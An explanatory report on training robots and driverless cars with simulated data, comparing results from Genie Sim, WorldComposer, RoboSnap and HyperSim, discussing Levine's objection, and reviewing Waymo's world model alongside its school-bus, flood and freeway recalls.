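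Agents could also make the choices easier to see. A person who builds a scene by hand rarely writes down why a box is brown, but an agent can record every prompt, setting and rejected video. It can also produce a second dataset with different proportions overnight. This helps only if somebody asks for the record and compares it with real falls. Docca describes a start-up, MicroAGI, whose agents build and calibrate the simulations it uses to train a robot arm to swap network cables. The arm's performance with real cables can expose a bad choice, but a dataset of rare accidents offers fewer chances to check.

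### Dependence on one supplier

A robot company can now build its scenes in Omniverse, train in Isaac Lab, generate video with Cosmos and start from GR00T 2, Nvidia's Cosmos-based robot model. All of this runs on Nvidia's processors. Even competitors use Nvidia's tests. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presents a rival robot model with a record score on RoboLab, whose leaderboard Nvidia hosts. Black Forest Labs also belongs to the Cosmos Coalition, a group of companies that develop world models with Nvidia, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 open world foundation model for physical AI*.

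Many companies collect data by watching people, which meets resistance from the public and regulators. In *Toward a political economy of synthetic data* (2022), the media scholar James Steinhoff argues that synthetic data attracts investment partly because it avoids this resistance, but also because it automates the production of automation. If data no longer has to come from people, a company that owns the means of generating it depends less on other people.

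Cosmos Data Factory fits this description closely, since software agents use one AI model to make training data for another. But Nvidia still needs people. GR00T 2's training data included 100,000 hours of video and movement data recorded from a person's point of view, according to Docca. Cosmos 3 also learned from a huge amount of real video. These recordings are now used at an earlier stage, and most users of the generated data never see them.

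Nvidia replies that its tools are open. Nvidia's *LLM Info* lists the Cosmos 3 models, training software and datasets as open, and the licence allows commercial use. Isaac Lab and the Newton physics engine are open source, and other companies' programs can read OpenUSD files. A dissatisfied customer can keep its scenes, copy the model and retrain it on its own recordings. Openness also makes independent testing easier. Wang's team ran Cosmos 3 Nano on a single gaming graphics card without needing Nvidia's permission.

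This is a good answer to the fear that Nvidia could lock customers out of their own data, but it is less convincing about costs. Few companies could afford to train a replacement for Cosmos 3, and the open models still run best on Nvidia's hardware. Park reports that Sim-Auto needs 16 Nvidia data-centre processors to simulate seven cameras and a laser scanner at 16.7 frames per second.

Openness also doesn't prevent everyone from making the same mistake. Suppose five robot companies each build their own simulator, and each simulator has a 10% chance of missing a certain hazard. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

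$$0.1^5=0.00001,$$

or one in 100,000. If all five use the same simulator, the chance is one in ten. Real simulators are never fully independent, since their builders read the same papers and use many of the same assets, but the more companies share, the closer they come to the second figure.

A company can reduce this risk by testing its policies in more than one engine. Isaac Lab 3.0 makes this easy by letting users switch between Newton and PhysX, the engine Isaac Sim used for rigid objects in *GAUGE*. On the turntable, one engine's error was more than a hundred times the other's, so a policy that worked in only one of them would need a trial on a real turntable.

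## Humanoid robots trained on simulated demonstrations: Genie Sim 3.0

Handling objects is harder to learn in simulation than walking, and most teams still ask people to demonstrate each task on a real machine. In January 2026 the robot maker Agibot presented Genie Sim 3.0, which instead uses Nvidia's Isaac Sim to produce scenes and demonstrations for its humanoid robots. In *Genie Sim 3.0*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of a model on real demonstrations and another on simulated ones, then tested both on a real robot. The version trained on simulated data scored higher on average, but for several tasks it had three times as many demonstrations to learn from.

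### From a sentence to a demonstration

A builder describes the scene in ordinary language, and the software does the rest:

1. A language model turns the request into a list of objects, with their sizes, colours and positions relative to each other.
2. A search finds the closest matches in a library of 5,140 objects in 353 categories. Each object already has a mass and a collision shape.
3. The language model writes a short program that places the objects, leaving their exact positions, the layout and some of the choice of objects to chance.
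4. Running the program again and again gives thousands of different scenes within minutes.

The demonstrations come from two sources. For long or complicated tasks, a person wearing a virtual-reality headset steers the simulated robot. For the rest, a planning program works out the movements from grasp positions stored with each object. It prepares several ways of doing each step, and if one fails, it rewinds the simulation and tries the next. This is efficient, but a robot trained on these demonstrations will probably get few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because failed attempts are rewound.

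Agibot's full dataset has more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations covering 200 tasks. The demonstrations vary in layout, lighting, camera noise, the robot's starting position and the wording of the instruction.

### Real and simulated demonstrations compared

The model in the experiment was π0.5, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the robot's movements. Its developer, Physical Intelligence, had already trained it on a large amount of real robot data. Yin's team trained it further on one kind of demonstration at a time and gave each version 50 trials on a real Agibot G1. These are the scores on the real robot, from 0 to 1, with averages added:

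| Further training | Select colour | Recognise size | Grasp targets | Organise items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 real | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 500 real | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 500 simulated | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 1,500 simulated | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

A score of 0.85 is impossible if each of 50 trials either succeeds or fails, so the scoring apparently gives partial credit.

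Training on 500 real demonstrations produced better results than training on 500 simulated ones on all four tasks. Increasing the simulated demonstrations to 1,500, while keeping the real ones at 500, reversed the result on every task. The comparison did not include 1,500 real demonstrations. If the average for real data kept rising at the same rate with each doubling, it would reach about 0.82, slightly above the 0.78 for simulated data. Two data points are a weak basis for this projection, but they give no reason to think that a simulated demonstration is better than a real one.

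The team then added four tasks: packing in a supermarket, sorting fruit, putting a block into a drawer and a two-armed handover. Over all eight tasks, models trained on simulated data had an average real-world score of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for those trained on real data. The whole lead came from the original four tasks. On the new ones, the averages were 0.88 for simulated data and 0.89 for real data, and two of these tasks were so easy that both kinds of model scored 0.95 or more. The paper gives only a range for the amount of simulated data, 500 to 1,500 demonstrations per task, compared with 500 real ones.

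The meaning of the scores also depends on how closely the tests resembled the training. The team paired each real test setup with a simulated counterpart. If the training scenes were equally close to the real setup, the scores show that simulation can prepare a robot for a known workplace, which is useful, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar one. The paper describes what varied in training but not what changed between the 50 trials. Its separate robustness test, run in simulation, suggests that such changes could greatly affect the scores. In that test, π0.5 scored 0.71 with a new background and new lighting, 0.58 with the camera moved and 0.49 with the robot starting in a different position.

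### Equal episodes and equal cost

A team with a fixed budget has to choose whether to spend it on real or simulated demonstrations, so a fair comparison would hold the cost constant instead of comparing 500 of each.

The Genie Sim results suggest that it takes roughly 1.9 simulated demonstrations to match one real one. A straight line drawn between the two average scores for simulated data reaches the score of 500 real demonstrations at about 960 simulated ones. The 500 simulated demonstrations scored about as well as 260 real ones would have, which gives the same ratio.

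Let $c_r$ and $c_s$ be the cost of one real and one simulated demonstration, and $F$ the cost of building the simulated task in the first place. The two options cost the same when

$$F+960\,c_s=500\,c_r.$$

Yin and colleagues don't report their costs, but in *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) needed about 0.6 minutes on one gaming graphics card for each simulated demonstration. At invented prices of 50 cents an hour for the card and $2 for each real demonstration, including the time to put the objects back, the 500 real demonstrations cost $1,000 and 960 simulated ones cost about $5. If an engineer costs $60 an hour (also an invented price), simulation is cheaper as long as the engineer can build the task in less than about 16 hours.

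The answer depends heavily on the task. *Physical AI* reports a project in which operators recorded 135 demonstrations an hour by steering a real robot. At the same wage, each demonstration would cost 44 cents, and the engineer would have less than four hours to build the scene. Once the scene exists, though, another 1,000 simulated demonstrations cost about $5, while 1,000 real ones would cost $440 even at the faster rate. If the team needs a lot of data and extra simulated data keeps helping, an equal-cost test would therefore probably favour simulation by more than 0.83 to 0.75.

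The exchange rate of 1.9 applies only to this simulator and these tasks. A second experiment, described below, found a far worse one.

### Rebuilding a real room

Scenes assembled from a library don't match any particular room. To copy a real one, engineers now usually start with photographs or a scan and use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the room as a very large number of small, soft-edged, partly transparent blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until pictures of them match the photographs. To draw a pixel, it sorts the blobs from front to back and adds up their colours:

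$$c=\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k\,\alpha_k\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}(1-\alpha_j).$$

Here $c_k$ is the colour of the $k$-th blob and $\alpha_k$ is its opacity at that pixel. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the second 0.5, the first supplies 60% of the colour, the second supplies half of what is left (20%), and the remaining 20% comes from further back.

The blobs can show the room from new angles, but a robot would pass straight through them, so the simulator needs a second, invisible copy of the room made of solid surfaces. A neural network may also have to fill in what nobody photographed. Genie Sim's reconstruction tool, for example, generates extra views of areas the scanner didn't cover well.

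WorldComposer, a system from Peking University and its partners, starts from a single panoramic photograph:

1. Marble, a commercial model from the company World Labs, turns the panorama into blobs and a solid surface.
2. The software finds the tabletop, which is usually bumpy in the reconstruction, and flattens it to within 1 cm.
3. It rebuilds rigid objects, such as cups, from their images. For a microwave or a piece of clothing, it picks the most similar-looking item in a library, because a rebuilt one would often lack usable joints or physical properties.
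4. Printed markers on the real table help to line up the camera, the robot and the objects.

Capturing and calibrating the real setup takes about half an hour, and generating each scene takes about another half hour. A simulated microwave may look like the real one but have a much stiffer door.

*ROBOSNAP* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds a simulated scene from a single ordinary photograph. It reconstructs each object separately and then corrects their positions, since objects reconstructed this way tend to float or overlap. In ten test scenes, 43% of the objects fell over within three simulated seconds without the correction, compared with 10% with it. In five of its scenes, the team also replayed movements recorded on real robots, and in all five the simulated gripper picked up the right object and moved it to the right place. This is a better test than judging how the scene looks,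 because a cup a few centimetres out of place would make the grasp fail.

Neither test shows that the simulated objects have the right weights. A model that takes images and text estimates each object's mass and friction from general knowledge, but a full milk carton and an empty one look the same in a photograph. Zhang and colleagues list this method of estimation among their limitations.

### Digital cousins

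WorldComposer also generates "digital cousins" (introduced in the first section), which are variations on a real scene. A language model writes instructions for changing the furniture, materials, lighting or style, and Marble redraws the room. The program rejects a new room if it looks too much like the original. It also replaces the objects on the table with others of the same kind.

The prompt lists possible styles, including Scandinavian, industrial loft, rustic farmhouse, traditional Chinese and Japanese zen. This range is wider than most of the furniture libraries deliberately offer, though the styles resemble the preset options in a decorating program. The prompt also forbids any change to the position, height or size of the tabletop. That rule keeps the task possible, and it means that every cousin is a room where people work at a table of the same height and size, in the same place.

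Lu's team trained a small model, Diffusion Policy, on different mixtures and tested it on a real two-armed robot that set out tableware, opened a microwave and folded cloth. Each figure below combines 60 trials:

| Demonstrations | New rooms | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 33% | 27% |
| 50 from a simulated copy of the room | 33% | 25% |
| 100 real | 37% | 35% |
| 50 real, 50 from the copy | 33% | 35% |
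| 50 real, 50 with random lighting and textures | 48% | 40% |
| 50 real, 50 from cousins | 55% | 48% |

Training on the exact copy worked about as well as training on real data, which is a good result for the reconstruction, but adding the copy to real data barely helped. Adding the cousins helped a lot, producing 11 more successes in 60 attempts in new rooms than adding a second batch of 50 real demonstrations. They led random lighting and textures by only four successes, so that simpler method may do nearly as well.

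The extra real demonstrations apparently came from the same setup as the first 50, so they are a weak comparison for the cousins. Ten demonstrations in each of five real kitchens might have matched the cousins' results. The advantage of simulation here is that it supplies different kitchens without anyone having to find real ones. In a further test that kept the number of demonstrations the same, going from one simulated room to ten raised success in new rooms from 40% to 62%.

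### Training on both kinds of data

Most of these systems work best when the model learns from real and simulated demonstrations together, which engineers call co-training. If $L_s$ is the model's error on simulated demonstrations and $L_r$ its error on real ones, training minimises

$$L=\alpha L_s+(1-\alpha)L_r,$$

where $\alpha$ is the probability that the next training example is simulated. Zhang and colleagues tried four values of $\alpha$ on ten tasks. Each task had only 30 real demonstrations but 4,000 simulated ones from RoboSnap scenes. The table gives average success on the real robot:

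| Share of real examples in training | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32.7% | 29.3% |
| 60% | 41.7% | 42.7% |
| 20% | 35.7% | 31.0% |
| None | 17.3% | 15.0% |

In the best mixture, the model saw each real demonstration 200 times as often as each simulated one. Simulated data alone worked only about half as well as real data alone. In the Genie Sim experiment, about two simulated demonstrations were as useful as one real one, but here more than 130 weren't enough to match one real one. The robots, tasks and methods all differ, so the guessed weights and friction may not be the cause of the gap. Even so, Genie Sim's ratio isn't a reliable basis for planning a project with a different simulator.

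The simulated data also made the robot less sensitive to changes in its surroundings. When the researchers moved the camera, success with real data alone fell from 32.7% to 13.3%, while success with the best mixture fell from 41.7% to 31.7%. When the arm started in a different position, the success rates were 5.7% and 23.3%, respectively. The builders knew which six changes the test would include and deliberately put them all in the simulated data. This is a fair use of simulation, but it doesn't show how the robot would cope with a change they hadn't thought of.

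Results from HyperSim, in which a robot lifted a plug out of a deep bin, suggest what each kind of data contributes. As an earlier section described, adding suddenly moving objects to the simulation helped more than adding a photorealistic room. Dong and colleagues also measured how often the gripper reached the right position before the grasp. With the weaker model, ACT, the moving objects raised this from 10% to 45%, but success within three tries rose only from 5% to 15%. The robot got better at reaching the right position but still couldn't reliably lift the plug out. After the team added 35 real demonstrations, the gripper reached the right position 85% of the time and the robot succeeded 75% of the time. These results fit the idea that simulated contact is the weak point.

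With the stronger π0, the full simulation alone gave 75%, the 35 real demonstrations alone gave 70%, and both together gave 95%. The benefit of the simulated data didn't disappear as the team collected more real data:

| Real demonstrations | Alone | With simulated data, no photorealistic room |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 55% |
| 20 | 45% | 65% |
| 35 | 70% | 85% |

Each figure again comes from only 20 trials.

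*Physical AI* describes two other studies in which simulated data also improved robots' performance. Maddukuri and colleagues found that adding it improved real performance by an average of 38% across tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid, and that the benefit lasted up to 400 real demonstrations. In the object-pushing experiment mentioned in the first section, Wei and colleagues found that simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the team also collected more real data.

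### Simulation as a test

Testing is expensive too. A robot needs someone to put the objects back after every trial, so teams would like to compare their models in simulation and try only the best on hardware. The usual evidence for doing this is a correlation between simulated and real scores:

| Simulator | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Genie Sim 3.0 | One model with four training sets, on four tasks | 0.96 |
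| WorldComposer | Four models in familiar and new conditions, averaged over three tasks | 0.91 |
| RoboSnap | π0.5 on ten tasks | 0.89 |
| RoboSnap | π0 on ten tasks | 0.85 |
| WorldGym, a video model | Success on tabletop tasks | 0.78 |

The first figure is the square root of the $R^2$ of 0.931 that Yin and colleagues report, and the last comes from *Physical AI*. All five are high, but they measure different things.

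Genie Sim ranked the four versions of π0.5 correctly on every task, apart from one tie. Its simulated and real scores differed by about 0.05 on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model trained on 500 simulated demonstrations from one trained on 1,500, but not for the paper's comparison of different models, where the best two averaged 0.76 and 0.75 on ten simulated tasks.

RoboSnap's correlations compare tasks rather than models. They show that the simulator can be used to identify hard tasks, but this is less helpful for choosing between two models. Simulated success rates can also be far from real ones on a single task. For example, closing a laptop succeeded 50% of the time in reality and 73% in simulation.

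WorldComposer's figure hides larger errors. Averaged over all models and conditions, the success rates were as follows:

| Task | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Set tableware | 56% | 58% |
| Open microwave | 59% | 71% |
| Fold cloth | 47% | 28% |
| Average | 54% | 52% |

The simulator made cloth too easy and the microwave too hard. These errors nearly cancelled out in the scores averaged over the three tasks, which helped the correlation. The error on cloth is unsurprising given the poor satin simulations in the previous section. Lu's team also trained separate models for the two tests, using 100 simulated demonstrations for the simulated test and 50 real ones for the real test. The correlation therefore shows that a method that does well in one setting tends to do well in the other, but not that the simulator can predict how a particular trained robot will behave.

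### Errors that training and testing share

A simulated test is least reliable for a model that learned in the same simulator. *Physical AI* gives an invented example of a fleet of robots that open drawers in office kitchens. At one site the drawers keep stalling. Engineers rebuild that kitchen in simulation, and the simulated robot opens the drawer easily because the simulated drawer lacks the real one's soft-close damper and catch. A robot trained and tested in that simulation would have had a perfect record, and adding more simulated drawers without dampers wouldn't have revealed the problem.

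The simulated score of a policy $\pi$ can be written as its real score plus an error:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)=J_{\text{real}}(\pi)+b(\pi).$$

Training in the simulator favors policies with a high $J_{\text{sim}}$, and raising either term increases it. A policy can have a large $b$ because it has learned to exploit a missing damper, which a policy trained on real demonstrations had no chance to do. RoboSnap's correlations are therefore less reassuring than they look. Zhang and colleagues measured them only on models trained on real data, so the correlations don't show whether the test would still work for models trained in RoboSnap's own scenes.

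Genie Sim's results include both kinds of model and show no sign of this problem. Over the eight tasks, the models trained on simulated data scored 0.80 in simulation and 0.83 in reality. If they had been exploiting the simulator's mistakes, they should have scored clearly higher in simulation. That is good evidence for these tasks, most of which involve picking up solid objects and putting them down. The simulated test also included much harder tasks, such as clearing a desk, on which no model scored above 0.02, and the team didn't run those on the real robot.

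Engineers can't test a simulator's accuracy with the same real measurements they adjusted it to fit. *Physical AI* therefore recommends testing the corrected robot on other drawers, including some at other sites.

The same point applies to the claim that a robot learned without real data. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes robots that learned complex tasks "with zero real-world training data". The company builds its simulation from recordings of the real robot, its sensors, its surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task. The claim can be true of the final training step, but somebody still had to collect data in the real workplace. World Labs also says that an object's weight and friction may be uncertain, and that simple models don't capture how cables and packaging bend.

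### Levine's objection

Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, thinks the field expects too much of substitutes for data from real robots, including simulation, videos of people and recordings made with hand-held grippers. In his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI*, he compares them to the spork, a cross between a spoon and a fork that does neither job very well.

Levine argues that substitutes for real data may become less useful as models improve. A substitute teaches a robot something useful only where it matches reality or where the model can't detect the difference, and a more capable model detects more differences. It could then learn to act one way in simulation and another in reality, and the simulated demonstrations would teach it little about the real robot. Engineers can hide the differences, for example by removing details from the images, but a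 capable model could have used those details to do the task better. Levine concludes that substitutes can supplement real data but can't replace it.

One reader commented on the essay that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills before moving on to real opponents. Another suggested that simulations might improve faster than models learn to spot their flaws. Levine replied that about half of those who found the essay obvious thought it was obviously right, and the other half thought it was obviously wrong.

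The experiments support Levine's conclusion better than his explanation. The best results in RoboSnap and HyperSim came from mixing real and simulated data. Even the Genie Sim models trained on simulated demonstrations began as π0.5, which Levine's company had trained on real robots, so the demonstrations were only the last stage of training. But if better models gain less from simulation, as his explanation implies, π0 should have gained less than ACT. The opposite happened in HyperSim, where ACT did much worse with simulated data alone than with real data alone, while π0 did slightly better. π0's earlier training on real robots may explain this.

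Wei's pushing experiment challenges Levine's view more directly. The best models in that experiment could tell simulated images from real ones and benefited from both, and a modest visual difference between the two helped. According to a later analysis by Lei and colleagues, which *Physical AI* also describes, a model can use the same knowledge in simulation and in reality while using the visible difference to determine which physics applies.

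InternData-A1 is the most serious challenge to Levine's view because it used simulation for the early training as well. A model with the same design as π0, trained on 630,000 simulated demonstrations instead of π0's mostly real ones, matched the original, including on real robots. *Physical AI* notes that results like this are strongest for tasks such as grasping, where success depends mainly on shape and position. Levine could still be right about cloth, cables and tight fits.

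Levine's goal is also broader than any of these tests. In a 2025 interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that Physical Intelligence wants models that could in principle control any robot to perform any task, and no list of eight or ten tasks can settle whether simulation is enough for that. In May 2026, he was still arguing on the podcast Automated that progress depends on collecting the right real-world data. In another talk that year, *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, he discussed robots that improve from their own experience on the job, which would make real data cheaper and weaken the economic case for simulation.

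A direct test of his argument would be to train the same model from scratch in several sizes, each size once on real demonstrations and once on simulated ones that cost the same. If he is right, the advantage of real data should grow with the size of the model. Yin, Lu, Zhang and Dong compared different data or different models, but none varied only the size of a model.

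## Waymo's simulated roads and what its cars met on real ones

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities. It can't crash cars on public roads to teach its software about collisions, so it relies heavily on simulation. According to Waymo (2026), by February 2026 its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, and billions of miles in simulated worlds. The cars' mistakes on real roads are unusually well documented because American regulators publish the reports companies must file.

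### Replaying, altering and generating drives

In the simplest kind of simulation, a replay, engineers run new software on a recording of a real drive to see what it would have done. This works as long as the new software drives much like the old. Suppose a recorded car travels at 10 metres per second with a van 15 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software brakes at 4 m/s², so the simulated car stops after 2.5 seconds and 12.5 metres. The recorded van keeps its speed and covers 25 metres in that time, which leaves it 2.5 metres behind the car. It hits the car a quarter of a second later, although a real van driver would almost certainly have braked.

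Engineers can replace the recorded van with a simulated one that reacts, but the result then depends on their model of van drivers. If simulated drivers brake faster than people do, sudden stops will look safer than they are.

The images need replacing too. If the new software changes lanes, the recording contains no view from the new lane. Gaussian splatting, the method described in the previous section for rebuilding rooms from photographs, can supply views close to the original path. Waymo reports that these reconstructions break down when the new route strays too far from the recorded one, because the sensors never captured what the car would now see. A model that generates images can supply the missing views. In one published example, the simulation follows a real drive, then switches to generated images while the car avoids a vehicle coming the wrong way.

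Engineers can alter a recorded drive to ask what would have happened if the car had behaved differently, such as whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of giving way. They can also generate the whole scene without a recording.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo announced its generator, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It is an adaptation of Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates 3D environments a user can move through. Waymo's engineers control a scene in three ways:

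- Driving actions: they specify how the car moves, and the model generates what its sensors would record along that path.
- Scene layout: they set the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and where other road users are and what they do.
- Language: they describe a change in the weather or time of day, or an entirely new scene.

The model can also convert ordinary dashcam or phone video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same place. Waymo considers this the most realistic option because the content comes from real footage.

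Besides camera images, the model produces lidar data. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. If an echo returns after time $t$ and $c$ is the speed of light, the object is at a distance of

$$d=\frac{ct}{2}.$$

Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means that something is 30 metres away. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos, which contain no laser measurements. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar output that matches the output of the company's own sensors. Waymo's announcement shows the results as moving 3D clouds of points, including one of an elephant, but gives no figures for their accuracy.

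Long scenes are harder to simulate because they need more computing and their quality tends to decline. Waymo made a more efficient version of its simulator for these scenes, such as a car edging through a narrow lane.

The published examples include a tornado, a raging fire, snow on a street lined with palm trees, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, and a broken-down truck blocking the road. Others show a lion, a tumbleweed the size of a car and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

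### Somebody still has to think of the elephant

Generating such scenes is useful because real driving produces them so rarely. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). At that rate, the fleet would meet a once-in-100-million-miles event about once a year. One example a year is far too few for training, and engineers can't wait that long to test each new release.

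But the generator produces an elephant because somebody asked for one. None of the examples in Waymo's announcement shows a school bus with its stop sign out, a city whose traffic lights have failed, or a freeway lane closed off by cones. An engineer could probably create all three with the scene controls, and Waymo may well have done so privately, since the announcement shows only selected examples. Waymo also can't learn from the model how often such things happen, so its engineers still choose the frequencies.

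Even when someone thinks to simulate an event, the model may generate it convincingly but wrongly. The ordinary version of Genie 3 was among the video models that got motion wrong in the tests described in the section on Nvidia, though those tests did not cover Waymo's adaptation. Rare events are the hardest to check because Waymo has few real recordings to compare the simulations with.

This could matter in a flood. A lidar on a car's roof, 2 metres above the road, might send out a beam that meets calm water 20 metres ahead. At such a shallow angle, the water reflects much of the light forward like a mirror. If that light hits a wall 5 metres further on and returns by the same path, the lidar records a point half a metre below the road. A generator that hadn't learned this could instead place a neat layer of points on the water's surface. The picture would look right, but driving software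 trained on it might learn to recognise floods by a layer of points that real floods don't produce.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on the side of the bus, is extended. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and judged that similar incidents had very likely already happened.

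Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded many more. The school district had documented 19 by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but the company declined.

Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The software has a feature that keeps the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the update, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

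Engineers identified the problem in October. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority. A software recall doesn't necessarily take cars off the road, and Waymo filed this one on 10 December, after the update was complete. At that point it knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued. In early December the Austin school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed, and the total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

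At least one of the later cases had another cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin, and its software sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

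Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, doubts that the recall report explains everything. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that many of the cars on video didn't visibly stop or even slow down, so they can't all have stopped and then moved off to clear the way. He also notes that Waymo's roughly 200 cars in Austin had committed 24 violations, or 12 per 100 cars, and puts the figure for human drivers there at about 1%.

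That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a taxi drives much more than a private car. Waymo's 3,067 cars drive two million miles a week in total, or about 34,000 miles a year each, roughly three times the American average. Adjusting for mileage reduces Waymo's figure from 12 to about 4 per 100, still much worse than Koopman's figure for human drivers. A better measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus, but neither Koopman nor the school district gives that figure.

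In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed its software fix. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, as reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

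### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars froze and caused traffic jams, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

The software already had a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the software also sometimes sent a remote helper a request for confirmation, and with so many lights out at once, the requests piled up. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks out of caution early on, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

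Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. Cars hardly wait at 79 requests a minute, but at 100 the queue grows by 20 every minute and reaches 600 cars after half an hour. The last of them will be stuck for seven and a half minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction and in front of other Waymo cars. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, and that this is hard to untangle if the company treats each car separately.

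Finding this problem in simulation would have required simulating the whole fleet and its remote helpers, rather than one car at one dark traffic light.

Waymo suspended its service during the outage and had its cars pull over. Afterwards it began sending them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures.

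### A child, a flood and freeway roadworks

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The document doesn't identify a defect or any change to the software.

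On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but it only slowed the car and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over this one event, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo immediately kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy.

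The freeway problems began the same month, when six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks on 11 and 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, then relaxed the restrictions after improving how it identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both.

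Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The update improved recognition of roadworks, gave them priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside them. Freeway rides began returning on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In a separate incident on another freeway, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the Highway 101 site (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The company then stopped freeway rides in its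 other markets too.

In late November, Waymo issued two more recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One concerns cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says the cars will stay off freeways until Waymo has a final fix.

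Koopman argues that a company should keep its cars out of any situation they can't yet handle. Waymo did this for floods and freeways but not for school buses, although Austin's school district had asked it to and had proposed the hours to exclude.

### Was the simulation at fault?

A Waymo car might fail on the road because nobody simulated the event, because engineers simulated it wrongly, or for another reason, such as a remote helper's mistake. The recall reports on school buses, floods and the spring roadworks don't mention simulation, and Waymo doesn't publish a list of the scenes it tests. The available facts still narrow down the possible causes.

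Waymo had already considered flooding, since it had published a simulated flood two months earlier. The car's sensors also worked, and its software detected the water but responded wrongly. Waymo may never have simulated a flood on a 40 mph road, or it may have simulated one and counted slowing down as a success. In the second case, the error would lie in the definition of success rather than in the images or the physics.

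With school buses, the August update passed whatever checks Waymo ran before release. So did the November fix, which went out after "successful validation", according to the recall report. The checks evidently missed something, perhaps because they included no suitable bus scene or because the simulated bus didn't trigger the faulty prediction. Waymo also collected data on the buses' light patterns in the Austin car park, which suggests it wanted more real examples of how they look. On 12 January, however, the immediate error was the remote helper's wrong answer.

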